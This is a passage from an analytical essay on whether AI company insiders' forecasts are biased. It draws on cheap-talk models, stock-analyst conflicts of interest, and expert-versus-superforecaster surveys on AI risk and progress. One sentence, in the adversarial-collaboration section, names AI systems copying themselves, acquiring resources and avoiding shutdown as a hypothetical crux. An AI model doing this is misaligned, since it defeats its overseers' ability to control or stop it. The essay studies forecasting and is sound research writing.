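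The employee can still credibly send a coarser message, either "below 70" or "above 70", and the regulator then sets the strictness at the middle of that range, 35 or 85. An employee who has seen exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the messages. An employee who has seen a lower value prefers 35 and one who has seen a higher value prefers 85, so neither has a reason to lie. The example follows the simplest case in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal action. If the employee wants rules only 1 point looser, the messages can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, but at 25 points or more they carry no information.

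"Above 70" is more informative than "below 70" because it narrows the evidence to a range of 30 points instead of 70. A high forecast of risk from someone who opposes regulation therefore deserves more attention than a low one, and the reverse would hold for someone who wants stricter rules.

A trigger gives the regulator only two choices, so an employee's forecast can convey even less. An employee who would oppose the new requirements at any level of risk can't credibly say anything about that level. One who would accept them if the risk were above 20% can reveal at most whether it is above 20%, which doesn't help a regulator tell whether it is 4% or 8%. Small scoring payments barely help. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) added a penalty for false messages and found that, as the penalty shrinks, the results become almost the same as with no penalty.

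Wolitzky explains that when two advisers know the same fact but have different interests, the person they advise can make honesty the best choice for each by threatening to respond to any disagreement with an extreme action both would dislike. For example, a regulator might ask a product manager and a safety researcher separately about the same internal test. The threat works only if both have seen the result and haven't agreed on what to say.

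All these models assume that forecasters know the truth and pursue their own interests without scruple. Real insiders are less certain and less calculating, so the models describe what the incentives would allow rather than how people at AI companies behave.

### Evidence from stock analysts

Stock analysts give a better idea of how people with conflicting interests behave. An investment bank earns large fees for helping a company sell shares to the public for the first time (an initial public offering), and the bank's analysts then publish advice on whether to buy those shares. These "affiliated" analysts learn a lot about the company while the bank prepares the offering, but their employer wants to keep the client happy. Like AI company insiders, they could be better informed than others, more biased, or both.

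Michaely and Womack examined 391 offerings from 1990 and 1991. In the first year after each one, analysts issued 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 from the bank that had led the offering and 102 from other firms. Over the following year, the lead banks' picks did 5.3% worse than shares in companies of similar size, while the other firms' picks did 13.1% better. Adjusting for company size, industry and timing still left a gap of 15.5 percentage points. If the lead banks' analysts had honestly used better information, their picks should have done better than the others.

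Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because 12 of the 14 largest banks did better when recommending other banks' clients than their own. Shares recommended by affiliated analysts had also fallen by an average of 1.6% over the previous 30 trading days, while other analysts' picks had risen. Recommending falling shares looks like an attempt to support the price, but an analyst who sincerely believed in the company might also see them as a bargain. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether the cause was a strategic conflict of interest or the sincere optimism of the bank that had won the business. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. This is a small poll of opinions, though the bankers had no obvious reason to blame their own industry.

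Other evidence favours analysts with a conflict of interest. Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008), in *Do Non-Investment Bank Analysts Make Better Earnings Forecasts?*, found that analysts at investment banks forecast company earnings more accurately than analysts at other firms, and were less optimistic. Within the banks, affiliated analysts were more accurate than unaffiliated ones. Better analysts and greater resources explained part of the banks' advantage, but Jacob and colleagues also found signs that affiliation gave analysts useful information.

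The two studies measured different things. An earnings forecast can be checked against the company's accounts within months, while a "buy" recommendation is much harder to prove wrong. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) compared forecasts and recommendations from the same analysts, using data from 1994 to 2002. For companies that had recently sold shares, affiliated analysts gave an average recommendation of 4.02 on a scale where 5 means "strong buy", against 3.87 from unaffiliated analysts. Yet the affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were 7 cents a share lower.

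A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both recommendations and earnings forecasts. Among affiliated analysts, however, those whose recommendations were the most positive compared with other analysts' made the most negative earnings forecasts for the same company. Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that much of the distortion is deliberate. Company managers like enthusiastic recommendations, but shortly before announcing earnings they also like low forecasts, which are easy to beat. The low optimism that Jacob and colleagues found in bank analysts' earnings forecasts may therefore be a separate bias rather than a sign of independence. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that affiliated analysts were no more accurate about earnings than unaffiliated ones, which conflicts with Jacob and colleagues' result.

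The distortion varied a lot between analysts. Depending on the measure, a quarter to a half of the observations showed no clear sign of strategic behaviour. Analysts who had distorted their advice once were more likely to do it again, even for other companies. A forecaster's own record may therefore be a better guide to their bias than who employs them.

A change in American law provided a test of whether closer access makes biased analysts more accurate. From April 2012, the JOBS Act let affiliated analysts attend meetings with bankers and investors before an offering if the company had less than $1 billion in annual revenue. It left the rules on analysts' pay unchanged. In *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process*, Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) compared affiliated with unaffiliated analysts before and after the change, using larger companies, which the change did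 not cover, as a control group. With the extra access, affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate by 0.42% of the share price, or half a standard deviation, and more optimistic by a similar amount.

This is the best evidence that involvement itself can cause bias, because the law changed the analysts' access without changing who the analysts were. The evidence covers young companies when banks most want to sell their shares, so it may not apply well to routine forecasts. But it shows that better access can make forecasts worse if it also brings the forecaster closer to people who want a particular answer. An AI company employee who sees internal test results usually works alongside the team trying to release the model.

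The studies show clearly that affiliated analysts' recommendations are biased. Whether these analysts forecast earnings better than unaffiliated ones is unsettled and seems to depend on the period and the kind of access. A question about an AI benchmark score in December resembles an earnings forecast, since the result will soon expose a misreport. A question about an AI catastrophe by 2050 is more like a "buy" recommendation, though investors can check a recommendation against the share price a year later.

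Analysts without these ties are not reliably better. Groysberg, Healy and Chapman (2008), in *Buy-Side vs. Sell-Side Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts*, found that analysts at a large investment firm, who advised its own fund managers and had no banking clients to please, were more optimistic and less accurate than analysts at banks and brokerages. One reason seems to be that the firm kept more of its poor performers. *The superiority and disciplining role of independent analysts* also reports that independent analysts were less accurate than analysts with possible conflicts. However, the analysts with possible conflicts were more accurate and less biased when independent analysts covered the same company. This may be because independent analysts prefer companies that are easier to forecast, or because people exaggerate less when someone without their interest publishes a forecast of the same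 thing.

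## Where insiders, domain experts and superforecasters disagree about AI

Researchers could measure bias in stock analysts because analysts with and without a conflict of interest forecast the same companies. For AI, the nearest equivalents are a tournament and a few surveys that put the same questions to different groups. In the tournament, there was a very large gap between domain experts and superforecasters, but most of the experts did not work for AI companies. The surveys include insiders, and the gaps between professions are much smaller.

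### The 2022 tournament

The tournament mentioned earlier, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and domain experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Published summaries differ on the size of the two groups. A post by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while one by Bridget Williams and the institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures must be the correct ones, because Hadshar's own results count 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

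The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions within their own groups before revising their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and together they wrote about five million words of explanation.

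The organisers set aside bonuses for accurate short-run forecasts, to be paid in 2024 and 2030, and offered prizes for good written explanations. For questions that run to 2100, they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, as described earlier. Participants also gave their own forecasts of the long-run risks, without payment. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the published results rely mainly on those unpaid forecasts.

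The table gives median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
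| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 6% and 1% that Karger gives at one point in the interview for extinction from AI are actually the forecasts for extinction from any cause. A regulator who acts when the forecast probability of catastrophe by 2050 reaches 5% would have acted on the experts' median. The superforecasters' median would have had to be nearly seven times as high to trigger action.

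In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100, so part of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive.

The experts were more alarmed than the superforecasters about AI, but not about every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can estimate the asteroid risk from how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, but no such record exists for AI. The groups were also fairly close on what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected it by 2050. They disagreed much more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy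 would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament separated capability from consequences more directly by asking how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. But even when both groups assumed AGI would arrive, the experts' forecast was still six times the superforecasters'. Early knowledge of what AI companies are building would do little to narrow this remaining gap.

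### Four months of argument

Neither group persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and that this was easier on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts can also be explained without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to give an extreme forecast for 2024.

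The organisers could not measure persuasion very well because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, and some of those who left might have changed their minds. Karger watched the online discussions and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

People who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to be less worried about AI. The best fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. The best fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. But the best fifth of AI experts was only five people, which is a weak basis for giving good predictors more weight. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who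 belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

### Who the experts were

The tournament's domain experts typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). People from industry could take part, but the organisers did not recruit AI company staff as a separate group or report their forecasts separately. About 500 people applied after seeing invitations or hearing from colleagues, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

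One superforecaster who took part complained of not having noticed "anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". In this participant's view, the organisers had accepted anyone with a respectable publication on a relevant risk, and many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. Another participant, who was less worried about AI, said that most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially. These are personal impressions, but both participants thought technical knowledge was limited, even though they disagreed about the risk.

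The groups also differed in their social ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament provides little evidence about insiders, though people sometimes cite it to show that those close to AI overrate its dangers or that superforecasters underrate them. It does provide a baseline. Two groups made up mostly of outsiders, with similar access to company secrets, gave median probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of eight. If an organiser finds that insiders' median differs from everyone else's by a similar factor, that difference alone is not a sign that their employers have influenced them.

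### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the same institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify why they disagree. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts.

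Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason they disagreed. They also mostly agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

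Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. One of the best was METR or a similar evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought it only about 1% likely, so the expected increase was 0.009 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9). In a typical pair, the sceptic and the concerned participant were 22.7 points apart, and one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

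The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. The median date by which participants expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

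Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. An AI company employee could hold either view, and access to unreleased models would not settle which starting point is right.

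The organisers chose all 22 people for their opposing views, so the project doesn't show how common either view is, or that experts generally fail to persuade superforecasters. One reader replied that people who work on AI safety have a reason to believe in the danger, because if they are right their work is among the most important in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% and not 0.1%. Most AI safety researchers outside companies have the same incentive, so leaving out insiders would not remove it.

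### Panels that include insiders

The forecasts quoted earlier for catastrophe under slow and rapid progress come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. As the institute described it in 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

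Twenty of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. These 20 made up 6% of the experts. The true number of insiders was probably somewhat higher, because other companies also develop frontier models and some of the professors may own shares.

In the first three surveys, the institute compared every pair of professions on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about 20. That excess would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but the same people answer many questions and each profession appears in half of the pairs. The result is at most weak evidence that the professions differ, and it does not support the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff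 are enthusiastic.

The leaders of AI companies have made different predictions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was five to ten years away. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, had put the chance that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

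LEAP's experts were much more cautious. On average, they expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario that matches some of these claims. Amodei had also said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, whereas the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030.

These leaders' statements should not be treated as the insider view. The leaders were speaking publicly for companies that need investors and recruits, while the industry members of LEAP were answering a survey. This difference suggests that an organiser should not use quotes from chief executives to replace missing insiders' forecasts.

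Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI, published by the Chicago Fed, also compared professions. The organisers invited 454 people who develop language models at leading companies and 1,755 staff at well-funded AI companies, with some overlap between the lists. The sample included 27 industry staff, little more than 1% of those invited. Employees who worry about revealing confidential information may have been among the first to decline, and the survey could not have detected this.

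The median respondent in each of five groups (economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public) expected substantial AI progress by 2030 and annual US economic growth of about 2.5%. Karger and colleagues found that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. They also found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The tournament's follow-up survey found similar results on extinction.

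Small differences between groups can still affect a pooled forecast. A shared bias of 5 points is hard to notice among forecasts that vary by 20 points, but averaging reduces the variation without reducing the bias.

### What small samples can miss

With only 20 or 27 insiders, a survey can easily miss a real difference. A standard comparison of two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% threshold when that difference is about 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of individual forecasts and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

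One LEAP question asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points. With that much spread, a difference between the 20 employees of leading companies and the other 319 experts would be detectable only if their averages were about 19 points apart. The averages of all 76 industry members and the 68 economists would have to be about 14 points apart.

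Grouping frontier company staff with other industry staff makes a difference even harder to see. If the 20 frontier company employees gave answers 20 points higher than everyone else's, the industry group's average would rise by only 5 points, and the comparison between professions would probably not show it.

Forecasts of catastrophe vary far more in relative terms. Suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of ten, such as the difference between 0.3% and 3%, and that all 20 employees report half the probability they believe. On a logarithmic scale, halving a forecast moves it only 0.3 standard deviations, and a survey of LEAP's size would detect that bias about one time in four. The same bias lowered the median of the regulator's 20-person panel from 5.5% to 4.0%, below the trigger.

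On a panel as large as LEAP, however, removing the 20 employees would hardly change the median. With 339 experts, the median is the 170th forecast from the bottom. Removing the employees would leave 319 experts and move the median by at most ten ranks in the original order, to the 160th forecast if the employees had all given the highest forecasts, or to the 180th if they had all given the lowest.

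On the drug question, where the median was 25%, a shift of ten ranks would move the median by 2 or 3 percentage points, to somewhere between 23% and 28%, if the forecasts are spread evenly between the quartiles. The median might not move at all if many experts give the same round number. Removing all 76 industry members could shift the median by up to 38 ranks, to roughly the 39th or 61st percentile of the original panel.

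Removing k people moves the median by at most k/2 ranks. The five insiders on the regulator's panel are a quarter of its members, so excluding them can move the median by at most an eighth of the panel's ranks. For LEAP's 20 employees, the limit is about 3% of the ranks. The mean has no such limit, because one person's forecast can be far from the rest. If the 20 employees put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and the other 319 experts averaged 5%, removing the employees would lower the mean from 6.2% to 5%.

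### How the gap had changed by 2026

In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts on 69% of the questions about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. By the spring of 2026, they had come to expect as much progress as the experts on several important questions, and more on some.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected most of the panel to agree by 2047 that AGI exists, and the median expert by 2050. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human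 labour. The three-year difference is small compared with the median expert's own range, which ran from 2039 (a 25% chance) to 2065 (a 75% chance). In the 2022 tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, the superforecasters' date was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' date of 2046.

Superforecasters also expected AI to reach 80% success by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that the smaller AI-driven disaster discussed earlier, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050, compared with 62% for experts.

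The best evidence of a real change comes from a question that LEAP asked twice, because the same people answered it each time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, scores 7 and a "technology of the century", such as electricity, 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half.

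Agreement about AI capabilities and about events that kill 50 people need not extend to events that kill 800 million. For the latter, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports only the experts' medians, so it doesn't show whether the tournament's sixfold gap on catastrophe by 2100 has shrunk. Even so, an organiser who replaces insiders with superforecasters can no longer assume that this will produce a forecast of slower AI progress.

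### Four explanations for a gap

When groups disagree, the cause could be information, interest, selection or different starting assumptions. Each would produce a different pattern, which an organiser can check for.

| Cause | Where the gap should be largest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Questions that close soon and depend on unpublished facts | Sharing or publishing the facts |
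| Interest | Public statements, and forecasts by people with the most at stake | Private answers, or removing the stake |
| Selection | Panels that recruit each group through a different network | Recruiting all groups in the same way |
| Starting assumptions | Questions about events with no precedent | Very little until the outcome is known |

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament had months to share what they knew, but the gap between their forecasts remained. That counts against differences in knowledge as the main cause of their disagreement, though few of the experts had company secrets to share. Such differences are a more plausible explanation for the changes in LEAP. Superforecasters raised their forecasts more than experts did over nine months of visible AI progress, as we would expect if they had started out knowing less about the technology.

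Self-interest could plausibly explain the gap between company leaders and LEAP's industry members, because the leaders have more at stake and were speaking in public. But the gap could also arise because leaders know more than most of their employees, or because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to found AI companies. An organiser could learn more by asking the leaders the same questions in private and comparing their answers with their public statements. A large difference would suggest self-interest, while matching answers would rule out deliberate misreporting but not motivated belief.

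Selection could account for much of the tournament's result, given how many of its experts had ties to effective altruism. LEAP recruited more widely and found smaller gaps, which fits this explanation, but it also began three years later and asked mostly different questions. Selection and information can be hard to separate even within a single survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

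Different starting assumptions best explain the disagreement about extinction. The two groups agreed about asteroids, where they had a historical record to use, but disagreed about AI even when they assumed the same technology. In the tournament, people who thought one threat to humanity was likely also tended to think the others were, including threats as different as pandemics and nuclear war. Karger cautions that this could reflect general optimism or pessimism, or a reasonable belief that the risks are connected, and that the data are not enough to tell which.

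Of the explanations for the disagreement, only a difference in information implies that one group's knowledge will make its forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions with known answers.

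## Who has forecast AI more accurately so far

The two groups in the tournament were about equally accurate overall, but the domain experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute looked back at four AI results: language models' scores on three benchmarks, and their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to these results in 2022.

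| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. On average the experts gave odds of about 3 to 1 against what happened, and the superforecasters about 9 to 1. If the four results were independent, they would be 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would do badly on every one. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

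The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who are optimistic about a technology may be more likely to specialise in it, which would explain both results even if the AI experts had no special foresight.

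Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such algorithms.

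The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though no more accurate than the extended trend. The gain over individual forecasts was more than five times the gap between the groups, so on these questions pooling many forecasts mattered much more than picking the right kind of forecaster.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a newsletter, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

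| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

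The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. It was 47% too low on revenue. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Even tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the right answer, compared with 87% on RE-Bench.

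People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than people who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Believing that transformative AI is close, as several company leaders do, is therefore no sign that someone will forecast the next year well.

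Company information helped, at least for a while. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. An OpenAI employee who knew o3's score in advance could have raised their forecast before the other respondents did. But they might also have overshot, as many people did when they took one sudden jump as a sign of more to come.

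Inside knowledge might also have helped in forecasting scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would invite scrutiny. Staff who knew what their managers were willing to publish could have corrected that mistake.

### How 2026 overtook the forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone would have done well by expecting what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. This ranking is Todd's reading of selected forecasts, since nobody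 has scored all the groups on the same questions.

LEAP's data support the claim about experts and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, had forecast 97% for 2030.

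A hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, gave a similar result even sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had together already solved three. The experts clearly expected progress to be slower than it was, but their error was smaller than it looks when the scores are given as percentages.

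METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the hours a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, LEAP's panellists forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Superforecasters did not predict slower progress than experts on this question, so Todd's ranking may already be out of date.

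Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, by contrast, fears that his forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies will prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, did better than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, progress that the scenario expected to take a year would take 16 months. They were grading their own work, and other ways of averaging the same data gave results from 58% to 84%. Kokotajlo worked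 at OpenAI until 2024, so his experience there may have informed the scenario, though he wrote it after he left.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires that an AI working alone find the solution and that a peer-reviewed journal publish it. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters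 was December 2035.

OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. A computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checking software, certified the proof the next day. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

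Two of the people whose forecasts came close had run an AI company or its parent company. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such advances in July 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months after he said this.

Hassabis's statement also helped an outsider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who gave a 40% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030. The medians for LEAP's experts and superforecasters were 20.4% and 20.5%. Mayland said Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, after he considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He suspected some other forecasters had never seen it.

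Even so, Mayland may not get the better score. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. It took seven years to accept the only solution that came before AI's. The Riemann proof therefore cannot count before late 2028 and might not count by 2030. If the institute accepts a solution in time, Mayland's 40% will get a Brier score of 0.36 and the experts' median will get 0.63 (lower is better). If it doesn't, Mayland will get 0.16 and the experts 0.04, even though AI solved the problem. Mayland noticed the waiting period and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, a forecast that will score almost perfectly.

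### Company leaders' hits and misses

Other predictions by company leaders failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. According to Google's chief executive, AI produced just over a quarter of that company's new code at the time (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its shared projects. Some teams had reached 90%, and the whole company might have too if single-use scripts were counted. But the prediction missed its deadline even if Amodei meant only code at Anthropic.

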